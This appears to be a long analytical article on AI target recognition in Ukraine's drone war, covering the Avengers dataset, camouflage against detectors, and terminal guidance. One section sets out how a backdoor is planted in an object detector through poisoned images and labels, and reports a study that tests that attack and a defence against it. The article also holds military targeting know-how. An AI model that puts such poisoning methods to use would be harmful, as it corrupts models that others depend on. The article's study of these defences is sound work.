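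Avengers Labs offers the Avengers dataset, which covers tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and aircraft. In March 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, announced that Ukraine would let its allies train drone software on battlefield data (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). Under a cabinet resolution from the same month, applicants for access can't have owners or managers with ties to Russia, own a business there, be under sanctions or work in occupied territory.

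CSIS described an earlier version of the arrangement, in which a drone maker asks for footage that matches its product in flight altitude, camera and resolution, and trains its algorithm inside the ministry's system. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* explains that the developer writes and submits the code for training and testing the model, and the ministry's platform runs it on the data. Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, says developers can't copy or extract the footage. Outside firms audit the platform's security every year.

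This protects the footage, but it probably slows debugging. An engineer whose model misses a third of the howitzers normally starts by looking at the ones it missed. If the platform returns only scores, or only a few of the images, the engineer has to guess whether the cause is netting, blur or a wrong label. Myronenko doesn't say how much developers can see.

Foreign companies gained access later. On 24 August 2026, Britain signed an agreement that would make it the first international partner with access to Avengers Labs, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. A month later, it invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform. More than 30 Ukrainian companies were already working on the platform, and three products tested on it were in use at the front, the ministry told RBC-Ukraine (*Britain to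 test drone AI on Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform*). On 18 November, Denmark agreed to join, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026).

Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the ministry anonymises the data and delays its release to avoid endangering soldiers who are still fighting. She doesn't give the length of the delay. It hardly matters for teaching a model what a tank looks like, but if the delay is six weeks, even the newest available footage won't show a paint scheme that appeared last month. That is a serious drawback for anybody trying to fix a model in use at the front, though a minor one for a British company designing a drone for 2028.

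### What the published figures measure

The dataset contains 5 million annotated frames, and the detection system trained on it processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month, according to *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Earlier reports put the number of streams at around 50,000.

Five million frames would last about 46 hours at 30 frames a second, far less than OCHI's 2 million hours. Comparing hours slightly understates the dataset's value, because its frames come from tens of thousands of flights and so vary much more than 46 hours of continuous video would. The dataset is also large by Maven's standards, with enough images for 500 models at 10,000 images each.

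Avengers was at one point finding 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, according to a ministry figure reported by Gizmodo. That would be 624,000 a year, far more than the Russian army could put in the field, so the count almost certainly includes the same vehicles many times over. UNITED24 Media reports thousands of potential targets a month, which would be surprisingly low if both sources were counting the same thing. Neither explains whether a tank filmed by three drones on the same day is counted once or three times.

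The ministry said in 2025 that the system detects an individual object in 2.2 seconds. This figure does not measure how long the team needs to retrain the model.

In 2025 the ministry said Avengers found about 70% of enemy equipment, and in 2026 it said the system found 70% of all enemy targets. It doesn't say how it arrived at either number, and the later one may repeat the earlier. If both are recall (the share of real targets found), measured in the same way on comparable footage, they would be strong evidence that the team has kept pace with at least a year of Russian adaptation, possibly while adding infantry, who are harder to find than tanks. The ministry doesn't report precision, so readers can't tell how many false alarms come with the 70%.

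Any recall figure from combat footage may also be too high, because the targets that the model missed can be counted only if a person or another sensor found them. Suppose that drones film 150 vehicles. People find 100 of them, the model finds 70 of those 100, and the other 50 are too well hidden for either to notice. Measured recall is 70%, but the model has found only 47% of the vehicles. Matviyuk's remark that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets might therefore be compatible with the ministry's 70%, even if both were talking about the same software.

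### Bottlenecks

If labelling an average frame takes 30 seconds, labelling 5 million takes about 42,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 20 people. Frames with a dozen vehicles take longer, and annotators who can tell one Russian tank from another at 27 pixels are hard to hire. Models can do part of the job by drawing boxes for a person to correct, and the Avengers team built some to assist its analysts.

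When the enemy counters a model by repainting its trucks, a few hundred or a few thousand pictures of the repainted trucks may be enough to adapt it. Finding those pictures among 100,000 streams a month is harder, because the model that would normally pick out the trucks no longer recognises them.

Some footage never reaches Delta. A crew that has lost its satellite link can go back to using memory cards, but delivering them is not a priority under fire. The ministry doesn't publish the share of flights that go unrecorded. The gaps are unlikely to be random, because Russia places jammers around valuable equipment, so interference is most likely to spoil pictures of the vehicles it most wants to protect.

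Lost drones also leave gaps in the footage. A reconnaissance drone streams its video until it is shot down, so most of the footage survives. But if jamming cuts the link to an attack drone with an onboard recognition model in the last few hundred metres, the software steers it the rest of the way, and the explosion destroys anything the drone had stored. Unless a second drone was watching, nobody can tell whether it hit the truck it had locked onto or a bush beside it. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable can send clear pictures until impact, but they are expensive and can fly only as far as the cable reaches, as DroneXL points out.

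The bias towards targets already found is harder to see than any of these, and more labelling doesn't necessarily fix it. During training, everything outside the annotators' boxes counts as background. Suppose the footage shows 60 vehicles in the open and 40 under nets, and the annotators mark all 60 but only 10 of the 40. The model is then trained to detect 10 netted vehicles and ignore the other 30. If it learned to do this perfectly, it would find only 70 of the 100 vehicles but score 100% on a validation set labelled by the same people.

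Several parts of the pipeline can make this worse. VEZHA gives low priority to video of fields that look empty, even if they contain a well-hidden gun battery. Drones mostly fly where commanders already expect to find something. An annotator correcting a model's boxes may also pay less attention to places where the model drew none. The pipeline is therefore likely to improve fastest on vehicles that were already fairly easy to find.

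Other sensors can help find targets missing from the labels. A thermal camera may pick up a warm engine under a net, and an intercepted radio call may reveal a battery's position. Annotators can then return to earlier daylight video of the same spot and draw the missing box. Delta helps because it keeps the different kinds of evidence on one map. The team could also measure the bias by having experts search a random sample of the "empty" video every month.

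### Data poisoning

The gaps in the data in all of these cases arise by themselves, but an enemy can also deliberately plant misleading examples in the training data, which is called data poisoning. One version, called a backdoor, trains the model to respond to a trigger. For example, the attacker adds a small symbol to pictures of tanks in the dataset and changes their labels to "civilian car". The finished model still recognises ordinary tanks, so it passes its tests, but when the enemy paints the symbol on its real tanks, the model classifies them as civilian cars.

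In *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues tried an attack of this kind at the Dutch research organisation TNO. They collected 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, added a small coloured square to some of the training images, and changed the labels in those images to "military truck". They then trained two widely used detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv10, and counted how often the square made the model detect a military truck where there was none.

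The attack worked poorly. With 20% of the images altered, a level tested only on YOLOv10, it succeeded at most 10% of the time. With 30% altered, it succeeded 17–39% of the time, depending on the detector and the size of the square, and with 40% altered, 35–52% of the time. By that point, the models' F1 score (which combines precision and recall) had fallen on clean images from about 94% to between 62% and 77%, so any team with an untampered validation set would have noticed that something was wrong.

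Even the successes are doubtful, because the poisoned models often mislabelled clean images as trucks about as frequently as images with the square, or more so. Much of the effect may have come from the large number of wrong labels, and the models may have barely learned the trigger.

The team also built a detector for poisoned images using an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. Because the autoencoder was trained on ordinary photographs, it reproduces ordinary scenes well but makes larger errors on an odd coloured square. The detector finds the part of each image with the largest error and flags the image if that error is unusually high. Given one clean and one poisoned picture of military vehicles, it ranked the poisoned one as more suspicious about 94% of the time. The best existing method in the comparison did so 90% of the time, and another did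 little better than chance.

These are good results against a conspicuous square of fixed size. Mud or a realistic camouflage pattern would probably be much harder to detect. False alarms would also be a problem in a large dataset. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of the clean frames in a set of 5 million, people would have about 250,000 false alarms to check.

To poison 30% of the Avengers dataset, an attacker would have to plant 1.5 million frames, which seems infeasible. A small model trained on 10,000 frames is more vulnerable, because 3,000 frames would be enough to reach the same share. But to copy the Dutch experiment, the attacker would have to change labels as well as images, and the labels are inside the ministry's system.

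Russia can influence the labels without breaking in, however. When an annotator mistakes an inflatable tank for a real one, Russia has in effect planted a mislabelled example, even if it only meant to make Ukraine waste a drone. A few such examples do little harm, because an inflatable tank looks much like a real one. Models that companies train elsewhere are probably more vulnerable. Some Ukrainian developers use images from social media, where anybody can post, and many start from models that others have published. Liezenga and colleagues name open datasets and ready-made models as the main reasons the danger is growing.

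The Dutch results come from a laboratory, and neither the Ukrainian ministry's announcements nor CSIS's account of Avengers describes a poisoning attack. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no attack has happened, because the ministry may not have noticed poisoned data and would have good reason to keep it secret if it had.

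## Striped trucks, tyres on bombers and other camouflage aimed at machine vision

In late May 2026, Russian bloggers began posting photographs of army trucks painted with black-and-white stripes. They said the paint was meant to confuse the software on Ukrainian attack drones. This is the clearest public case of an army changing how its vehicles look to counter recognition models, but nobody has published figures showing that the paint saved any trucks.

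### The strikes on supply trucks

The trucks were in danger because Ukraine had found a cheap way to reach them. An officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov told The War Zone in June that supplies travel in a soldier's backpack or a car close to the front, and in trucks, tankers and trains further back. A car bringing fuel to the front might carry two canisters, about 40 litres, while a tanker deep in the rear carries several tonnes. Russia also can't guard every stretch of road that far back.

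The best-known drone in these "mid-range" strikes is the Hornet, a small fixed-wing aircraft that explodes on its target. Its American maker, Perennial Autonomy, belongs to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and doesn't disclose the drone's specifications. Shumlianskyi (*American Hornet*, 2026) pieced them together from press reports and Russian examinations of wreckage. The drone weighs about 15 kilograms, carries a warhead of up to 4.5 kilograms and costs less than €5,000. It usually flies along a road at 100–120 kilometres an hour, at a height of up to 200 metres.

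Ukraine has used Hornets since spring 2025, but the basic version has a range of only about 50 kilometres, according to the Azov officer. The corps modified its own drones over the winter and first used them in combat in January or February 2026. By mid-April it was hitting vehicles up to 65 kilometres behind the front, according to a report in the German newspaper Bild summarised in Khomenko's *Ukraine Deploys Ex-Google CEO-Backed AI Hornet Drones Against Russian Logistics*. By June the officer put the range at 250 kilometres. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, reports 130 mid-range strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May, after a rise that began in January.

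### Two patterns within days

According to Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express reported a striped KamAZ truck on 30 May. A day later, www1.ru's *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026) linked the stripes specifically to the Hornet's optical systems. By 1 June, two patterns had appeared on two makes of truck, according to Newdick's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (2026). One had broad, fairly straight stripes and the other had leaf-like swirls. Both covered almost the whole truck, including the wheels and tyres. The painters may simply have put white over the standard dark green.

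The swirls are more likely to be the work of a different workshop than a response to a Ukrainian update, though the broadcaster RFE/RL took them as a possible sign that the patterns were already evolving. For them to be a response, Ukraine would have had to collect pictures of the stripes, retrain a model and load it onto drones, and Russia would have had to notice and repaint, all in two or three days. The dates also show only when the photographs were published.

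A spokesman for Ukraine's Brave1 cluster told RFE/RL that Russia was "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine was continuously adapting. The spokesman declined to discuss specifics, so the remarks don't show that anyone had retrained a model on striped trucks.

### How unfamiliar paint lowers a detector's score

Obvious cues for a detector of Russian vehicles would include forest-green paint and the letter Z that Russian troops put on their equipment, according to RFE/RL. Stripes cover most of the green and add strong edges unrelated to the truck's shape.

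The extra edges matter because the first layers of a typical detector respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into larger shapes such as wheels and cabs. The strongest edge of a green truck on a pale road is usually its outline. On a striped truck, many of the strongest edges run across the doors and cargo cover, so the later layers receive a combination that was rare or absent in the training data. This probably lowers the confidence score, which may fall below the threshold.

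Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution" and may be more effective than many people realise. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, said that patterns missing from the drone's database would "certainly have an effect". Neither estimated the size of the effect.

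Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, went further and said that such paint "breaks the recognition process". Her remark comes from *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 article republished by Modern Ghana. The claim is probably too strong, because the paint doesn't change the truck's length, its shadow or the road under it. Detectors rely heavily on an object's surroundings, as the laboratory test with swapped backgrounds showed, and a striped truck on a road is still where a truck would normally be.

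The loss may therefore depend on how visible the truck was to begin with. Suppose the software marks anything that scores above 0.5, and the stripes take 0.2 off every score. A truck on an open road drops from 0.8 to 0.6, and the software still marks it. A truck half under trees drops from 0.6 to 0.4, and the software misses it.

The same paint makes a truck easier for people to spot. They know that a truck can be any colour, and a zebra-striped one stands out against fields and asphalt. Newdick concludes that the scheme is only worth using where no Ukrainian is likely to see the vehicle, even through a camera. On roads that soldiers and civilians share, the stripes also show that a truck almost certainly belongs to the Russian army, when without them it might be civilian.

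Most reports call the paint "dazzle camouflage", after the geometric patterns that the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917. Those patterns made it harder for a submarine's crew to judge a ship's speed and heading before firing a torpedo. Defense Express objected that machine-vision systems don't rely on such measurements. That is a fair criticism of the comparison, but the paint may still work, since unfamiliar colours can lower a detector's score without disguising a truck's speed.

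### What the camera can see at 400 metres

The Hornet's cameras pick up targets at an average distance of 300–500 metres, according to Shumlianskyi. A drone may not be able to make out the stripes at that distance.

Suppose the camera has a 60-degree field of view and its picture is 1,920 pixels wide. At 400 metres the picture covers about 460 metres of ground from side to side, so a 7-metre truck is 29 pixels long. A 30-centimetre stripe is little more than a pixel wide, and the light and dark paint largely blend into grey. At 100 metres the same stripe is 5 pixels wide and easy to see.

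| Distance | Width of ground in the picture | 7-metre truck | 30-centimetre stripe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 460 m | 29 pixels | 1.2 pixels |
| 100 m | 115 m | 116 pixels | 5 pixels |

If the real camera is similar, the truck first appears in the model's input as a small greyish vehicle, which is less familiar than a green one but much less unusual than one with visible stripes. The stripes appear only as the drone gets closer. They would show up sooner with a narrower field of view and later if the picture were blurred or compressed. The specifications of the Hornet's lens and sensor aren't public, so the calculation shows only that the stripes' effect could vary a lot with distance. Close-up photographs on social media probably exaggerate that effect.

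### Searching for a truck and attacking it

While a Hornet searches a road, its software marks objects and shows the operator each target's type on screen. The operator then decides which one to attack. RFE/RL describes a "choose-and-forget" sequence that could let one person oversee several drones.

Paint is most likely to work during this search. At 110 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300–500 metres in about 10–16 seconds. An operator watching one screen might well notice a striped truck in that time without a prompt from the software. An operator watching four screens relies more on prompts, and without one, the drone may pass the truck before the operator looks at the right screen.

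Ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second gives the model 300 chances to mark the truck. If it had a 1% chance in each frame, and the frames were independent, it would mark the truck at least once in about 95% of passes. But neighbouring frames look almost the same, so a model that misses a truck in one will usually miss it in the next. The software may also wait for several detections in a row before it shows a prompt, to reduce false alarms. Still, the truck looks larger and the angle changes as the drone approaches, so the paint is of little use unless it keeps the model's score low for most of the approach.

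Paint can't hide a truck from an operator who has already selected it. The guidance software then has to track the selected object, and it may not need to classify that object as a truck. Strong contrast may even make the object easier to track. A Russian blogger quoted in the France 24 article described the stripes as a defence against the Hornet's guidance in the last phase of flight, but Newdick presumes, more plausibly, that they are meant for the search phase.

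The paint would become more valuable if Ukraine took its operators out of the process, because a truck that the model failed to recognise would then be safe however obvious it looked to people. The Azov officer told The War Zone that the drones can recognise and attack a target without an operator, although the corps leaves the decision to a person. The Brave1 spokesman likewise said that a human always authorises a strike. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), a note from Humphreys's group, predicts that tactics like this paint will become common as AI takes over more of the work.

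### Thermal cameras and unknown software

A thermal camera forms its picture from heat, and a running engine is warm under any paint. Marijan and Defense Express both argue that stripes would offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on thermal imaging. Newdick says only that infrared cameras may be unaffected, "especially at longer wavelengths". At shorter wavelengths, infrared cameras mostly detect reflected light, so paint can still change the picture.

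This objection isn't decisive, because Hornets apparently don't generally carry thermal cameras. Shumlianskyi lists two daytime cameras, one facing forward and one facing down. Russian reports of a thermal camera on the drone began only in early spring 2026 and described it as experimental. Some Hornets have attacked at dusk, though they may only have had cameras adapted for low light. Ukraine also uses other drones against the same roads, and the Azov officer wouldn't name all of them.

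Nick Reynolds of the London defence institute RUSI points out that even with both kinds of camera, detection depends a lot on how the software combines them. If either camera alone can trigger a prompt, a warm engine is enough and the paint is useless. If the software averages the two scores or requires both to be high, a poor daylight score could still keep the truck off the operator's screen. Reynolds adds that whether the paint works also depends on whether it reduces the truck's heat signature or crews combine it with thermal camouflage.

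Even less is known about the recognition software. Russian forces have captured and taken apart a Hornet, but without the software that makes it work, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*. Unless they have since obtained it, they couldn't have tested their stripes on the real model before using them. They could test the stripes on other detectors, but the results might not carry over, because some families of detector lost far more accuracy than others on unfamiliar images in the landmine tests. One of the Russian bloggers who reported the stripes thought they were unlikely to have any effect on modern algorithms, but added that only combat would show whether they work.

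### Why a pattern may not last

Humphreys expects any one pattern to work for only a short time. He told RFE/RL that the model would need retraining on thousands of images of vehicles with the new paint, "after which the paint scheme could be changed and the cycle starts again."

If the stripes work, it is because the training data lack them, and every drone that films a striped truck helps to fill that gap. The more trucks the army paints, the more pictures Ukraine can collect. A single pattern is therefore unlikely to protect most of the fleet for long, unless Ukraine is slow to label the pictures or update its drones.

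Engineers can add stripes to existing pictures of trucks by computer instead of waiting for thousands of real photographs, and Newdick notes that developers can train algorithms quickly in a digital environment. They could also cover the trucks in the training images with many random patterns, so that the model learns to rely less on paint and more on shape. The next Russian pattern would then reduce its accuracy less. If this worked well, Humphreys's cycle would slow down or even stop. Newdick leaves open how hard it would be to overcome an endless variety of patterns.

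De Cubber says developers have to keep a model's range of targets narrow, so that one trained to find military buses doesn't extend the label to school buses. Training a model to ignore paint could make this harder, because paint is one of the things that distinguish an army truck from a civilian one of the same make. Such a model is harder to fool with stripes, but it may also flag more civilian trucks, which is dangerous on roads that both use.

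Newdick points out that Ukraine could train drones to hunt for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks similar. But Marijan warns that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Russia could also make such a model useless by changing the paint, or waste Ukrainian drones by painting the same stripes on wrecks.

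### Whether the paint worked

Ukrainian officers dismissed the stripes almost at once. "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as," Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a drone regiment, said on 3 June, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). Kolesnyk gave no figures, and a commander would have good reason to dismiss the paint even if it were working, because doing so might persuade the enemy to stop using it.

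In an interview published six days later, the Azov officer said that Russia had no effective countermeasure yet but might find one in a month or so. The measures he described were nets and people with shotguns every 50 metres along important roads. He didn't mention paint, but less than two weeks had passed since the first photographs, which is very little time to notice a change in losses.

Videos of burning striped trucks would show that the paint sometimes fails, but not how often it works, because a drone that flies past a truck without recognising it produces no dramatic video for a unit to publish. Measuring the paint's effect would require comparing the shares of painted and unpainted trucks that drones hit on the same roads in the same weeks. Neither army has published those figures.

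Even a complete count would have been hard to interpret at first. Suppose 5% of the trucks at risk had stripes, and drones made 130 strikes in a month, as in May. If the paint did nothing, about 6 or 7 of the trucks hit would be striped. If it halved the risk, about 3 would be. But even if the paint did nothing, 3 or fewer would be striped in about 11% of months by chance. The army might also paint the trucks on the most dangerous roads first, which would make the paint look less effective than it is.

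Later reports don't establish whether the stripes worked. In July, the Texas laboratory summarised comments Humphreys had made to The Economist, in which he again argued that striped trucks are unlikely to appear in training data, so an AI may not recognise them. That is a reason to expect an effect, but the summary includes no measurement of one. On 3 December, Zvezda, the Russian military's television channel, showed a Hornet that a mobile gun team had shot down with a machine gun on the R-280 highway. Half a year after the first stripes appeared, Hornets were still searching for targets on Russian supply roads, so the paint clearly hadn't ended the threat, though it may have saved some trucks.

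### Tyres on bombers

Russia had tried something similar three years earlier, when crews began laying old tyres on parked bombers and strike aircraft around August 2023. A satellite photograph from 28 August shows a Tu-95MS bomber at Engels air base with tyres on its wings and fuselage.

The tyres baffled many observers. The War Zone suggested that they were there to confuse Ukrainian missiles and drones with image-matching seekers, which compare the camera's view with stored pictures of the target. A recognition model has instead learned from many pictures and doesn't look for a match with any particular one. Tyres can disrupt both because they break up the outline of a wing. An image-matching seeker may then need only a new reference picture, while a recognition model needs new training examples.

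In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, used the tyres as an example in a discussion of AI models and data. Moore said that with tyres on top of the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

Newdick treats Moore's remark as confirmation of The War Zone's theory. It is better evidence than anything published about the stripes, because Moore was describing how models behave and was in a position to know. But Moore named no model and gave no detection rate, and the remark doesn't show that a Ukrainian weapon ever missed a bomber because of tyres. Moore also worried, in Newdick's paraphrase, that programmers could spend an inordinate amount of time on such a problem and gain very little once a new pattern arrived.

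A parked bomber is easier to target than a moving truck because a satellite can photograph it with the tyres on top. Planners can use that picture to update a missile's seeker or simply to work out the bomber's coordinates. They can't photograph every supply truck before a drone searches for it. But a ground crew can rearrange the tyres in an afternoon, which is faster than repainting a truck.

### Nets, decoys and painted outlines

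Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases to lure missiles onto empty concrete, according to RFE/RL, and it shaded warships in Crimea to break up their silhouettes. A painted aircraft might fool a model in images taken from directly overhead, but images taken at an angle would show that it has no height and casts no shadow. Neither RFE/RL nor Newdick reports how these measures affected any model.

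The nets over Russian supply roads are mainly barriers to stop drones from reaching the trucks. Russian assessments that Shumlianskyi cites describe them as ineffective against the Hornet and recommend interceptor drones instead.

Unlike zebra stripes, nets draped over a vehicle hide it from people too. The closest reported figure for their effect on a model is Matviyuk's estimate that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets, but that estimate covers every kind of camouflage. The Avengers team's unpublished test scores would probably show how much nets reduce recall. Ordinary nets may well cause more misses than stripes do, and the operator can't correct those misses just by looking at the screen.

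### Patterns designed against a particular detector

Researchers have worried for years about patterns that exploit the weaknesses of recognition models. In 2019, MIT Technology Review raised the possibility that tricks like those used to mislead a Tesla could fool attack drones or software that analyses satellite images. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026), a study of threats to AI analysis of satellite images, cites several experiments, including work by Adhikari and colleagues (2020) on patches as camouflage against aerial detection and by Du and colleagues (2022) on physical attacks against a detector for aerial images.

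Designers tailor such adversarial patterns to make a detector fail, usually with access to that detector or a similar one, whereas the stripes on the Russian trucks appear to rely only on being unfamiliar. This makes the stripes cruder but also less delicate, because a few splashes of mud could spoil a calculated pattern, while a muddy striped truck would still look unusual.

A convincing test of either kind of camouflage would use a real vehicle, filmed with and without the pattern from the same positions. It would cover the whole approach, from the distance at which a drone first picks up the vehicle to the last few metres, and include different angles, sunlight and shade. It would also use several detectors, including some that the pattern's designers had no access to. That last condition matters most for Russia because, without the Hornet's software, it would have to design a pattern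 against another detector and hope that the Hornet's had the same weakness.

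## Terminal guidance as an answer to jamming

Stripes do little to protect a truck once a drone operator has selected it, but a jammer can still save it if the operator has to steer by radio until impact. Terminal guidance is software that steers the drone through the last part of the flight without the radio link. This makes jamming near the target much less useful, but the drone then depends entirely on its camera images.

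### Losing the link near the target

Ukrainian operators told CSIS that about 10–15% of missions by small, cheap FPV drones succeed, and that even highly skilled pilots typically reach 30–50%.

Jamming is a large part of the reason for using terminal guidance. At 90 kilometres an hour, a drone takes ten seconds to cross the last 250 metres, roughly the range of a portable Russian jammer. If the pilot loses control at the edge of the jammed area while the drone is pointing two degrees off course, it will pass almost 9 metres from the target. In those ten seconds, a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour will move nearly 170 metres.

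The link can also fail without Russian jamming. Hills and buildings can block the radio signal as a drone descends to attack. Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, told CSIS that Ukrainian jammers frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones. Even a working link can lag by two to three seconds, during which the same truck moves 33–50 metres.

A drone pilot in the Kharkiv region, call sign Mex, hit what looked like a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away. Mex said there was "absolutely no way" the drone would have reached it without the extra guidance, according to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, which cites Reuters.

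### From lock-on to impact

With VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems, the pilot enters a PIN code before the mission, so Russian soldiers who capture the drone can't use its targeting. The pilot then flies towards the target area, watching an enlarged picture in the corner of the screen and a reading of signal quality. If jamming disrupts the link, the pilot switches on cruise control, which holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed zone.

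Once the pilot locks on to a target, the software flies the drone to the selected point by itself. If the link still works, the pilot can nudge the drone towards a weak spot in the armour. Manufacturers told CSIS that the system can hit targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour.

The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, sells TFL-1, a small camera and computer that replace an FPV drone's front camera. CSIS gave its price as $50–100 in 2025, and The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) puts the cheapest version at $150. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test outside Kyiv in which a pilot selected a moving car and let go of the control stick. The drone, which carried no explosive, flew to the car on its own.

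TFL-1 uses one algorithm to follow the target and another to fly the drone. A simple tracker saves the patch of the image inside the box around the target, then searches a small area of the next frame for the best match. It moves the box there, updates the saved patch and repeats the process about 30 times a second.

The target moves little between frames until the drone is close. In video from the 1,920-pixel camera assumed for the Hornet, a truck crossing at 60 kilometres an hour shifts about 3 pixels per frame at 300 metres and about 30 pixels at 30 metres, so the tracker has to search a larger area in the last second or so. Wind and vibration can shift the truck's position in the picture much more than its own movement does.

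The flight controller turns the position of the box into steering commands. Flying straight at a moving truck would leave the drone chasing it from behind, so a common method is to steer until the truck stays at a constant bearing. If the distance between them also keeps shrinking, the drone will hit the truck, just as two ships would collide under the same conditions.

ZIR, a module about the size of a bar of soap, also contains a recognition model that finds and labels possible targets. The company trained the model on openly available data to recognise infantry, trucks, artillery, tanks and several other classes, including civilian cars. It told CSIS that the software locks on from 1 kilometre away, works without a link for up to 3 kilometres and hits within about 90 centimetres. Fitting the module to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month, because engineers have to adjust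 each design by hand.

### Why a tracker decays more slowly than a recognition model

A tracker follows whatever patch of the picture the pilot selected, as long as that patch looks different from its surroundings, so it doesn't have to recognize the target. One Ukrainian crew used a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from Eric Schmidt's drone venture, against a building where Russian soldiers were thought to be sheltering. Piloted drones had missed the building. The Bumblebee lost its signal on the way down but stayed on course and hit an outside wall, according to *Ukranian Drones*, an online copy of what appears to be a New York Times report.

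When Russia repaints its trucks, somebody has to film them, label the footage and retrain a recognition model before it can adapt to the new paint. The pilot gives the tracker a fresh example on every flight, so its retraining lag for new paint is effectively zero.

If a branch passes in front of the truck, the tracking software may save part of the branch in its image patch, and after a few such errors the box can slide off the truck. That could explain why a Russian Lancet-3 turned away from an armoured vehicle and hit debris, though faulty steering could also have caused this.

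The table gives the effects one would expect from how each kind of software works. There are no published combat tests that compare them.

| Enemy change or condition | Tracker, after lock-on | Recognition model, while searching |
|---|---|---|
| New paint | Little effect; high contrast may even help | More misses until engineers retrain it |
| Smoke | Loses the target if the smoke hides it for long | Finds nothing behind thick smoke, even after retraining |
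| Nets and branches | Can follow a netted vehicle that the pilot has spotted | More misses; retraining helps if some of the vehicle shows |
| Wrecks and other clutter | May jump to a similar object nearby | More false alarms |
| Low contrast, as at dusk | Box may slide onto the background | Lower confidence scores and more misses |
| Sudden turns | Target may leave the search area | Little effect |

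Soldiers' reports fit much of this. Bohdan, a pilot in Ukraine's 110th Brigade, said in 2025 that AI targeting handled moving targets badly, such as a vehicle driving over uneven ground. The drone commander Heorhii Volkov found it most useful when a target was already burning and clearly visible. Both spoke to Euromaidan Press for *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*. A burning vehicle, which another drone has already hit, is bright and has usually stopped, so it is about the easiest target for a tracker to follow.

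Accounts differ on how well AI-assisted drones recognise targets. *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) cites an officer of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces who said that in battlefield tests the drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see, even though developers had trained the AI on plenty of footage of Russian tanks. A user quoted in *«Знайшов – уразив»* (Martyshchenko, 2026) praised software that detects a target from a kilometre away and draws a square around it when the person may not see it. Both could be right if they were describing different software, cameras or terrain.

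Real products don't always separate tracking from recognition. TFL-1's neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline during the approach, and a company employee told NPR that the network uses hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. If the software relies on those categories to hold its lock, an unfamiliar paint scheme might weaken the tracking too. In 2025 the company told the news site WhoWhatWhy that its system could distinguish between a truck, a decoy and a tank, but that ability can decline if Russia builds better decoys.

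### The hit-rate claims

CSIS wrote in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. This is the best-known figure for AI-guided drones, and it comes from interviews with officials and manufacturers, not from published mission records.

The numbers don't quite agree. CSIS also says strikes become three to four times more likely to succeed, which implies a starting rate of about 20%. But it says one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine, which implies a starting rate of 11–13%, and a rise from there to 75% would be about a sixfold gain. The figures probably combine several people's estimates.

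It's also unclear which missions the hit rate includes. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, of which 10 break down, 20 lose their link on the way and 10 never find a target. Terminal guidance can help only the remaining 60, so even perfect software would give a hit rate of 60%. A rate of 70–80% is possible only if few missions fail earlier, or if the count starts when the pilot locks on. Early failures seem to have been common. One Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that forces struggled to bring quadcopters with machine vision within range of a target, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

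A hit does not necessarily destroy the target. CSIS says the drones strike within a "reasonable radius", so a drone is likely to hit a tank but may miss its weakest point.

Developers make similar claims, but they have products to sell. DroneXL (2026) reported in January that a sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee promises direct hits more than 70% of the time. *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* (Smith, 2026) reports that in April two Ukrainian companies described an FPV drone fitted with TFL-1 as two to four times more effective in strikes. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that the first ten test launches of TFL-1 all hit. That is encouraging, but a system with a true hit rate of 74% would hit ten out of ten about one time in twenty, and tests don't include everything that goes wrong in combat.

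The German company Lancelot Systems says its model identifies Russian vehicles with more than 80% certainty. Pictures that its founder, Merlin Hipp, showed to Euromaidan Press have a percentage above each vehicle. Those percentages look like the model's confidence scores rather than measured accuracy.

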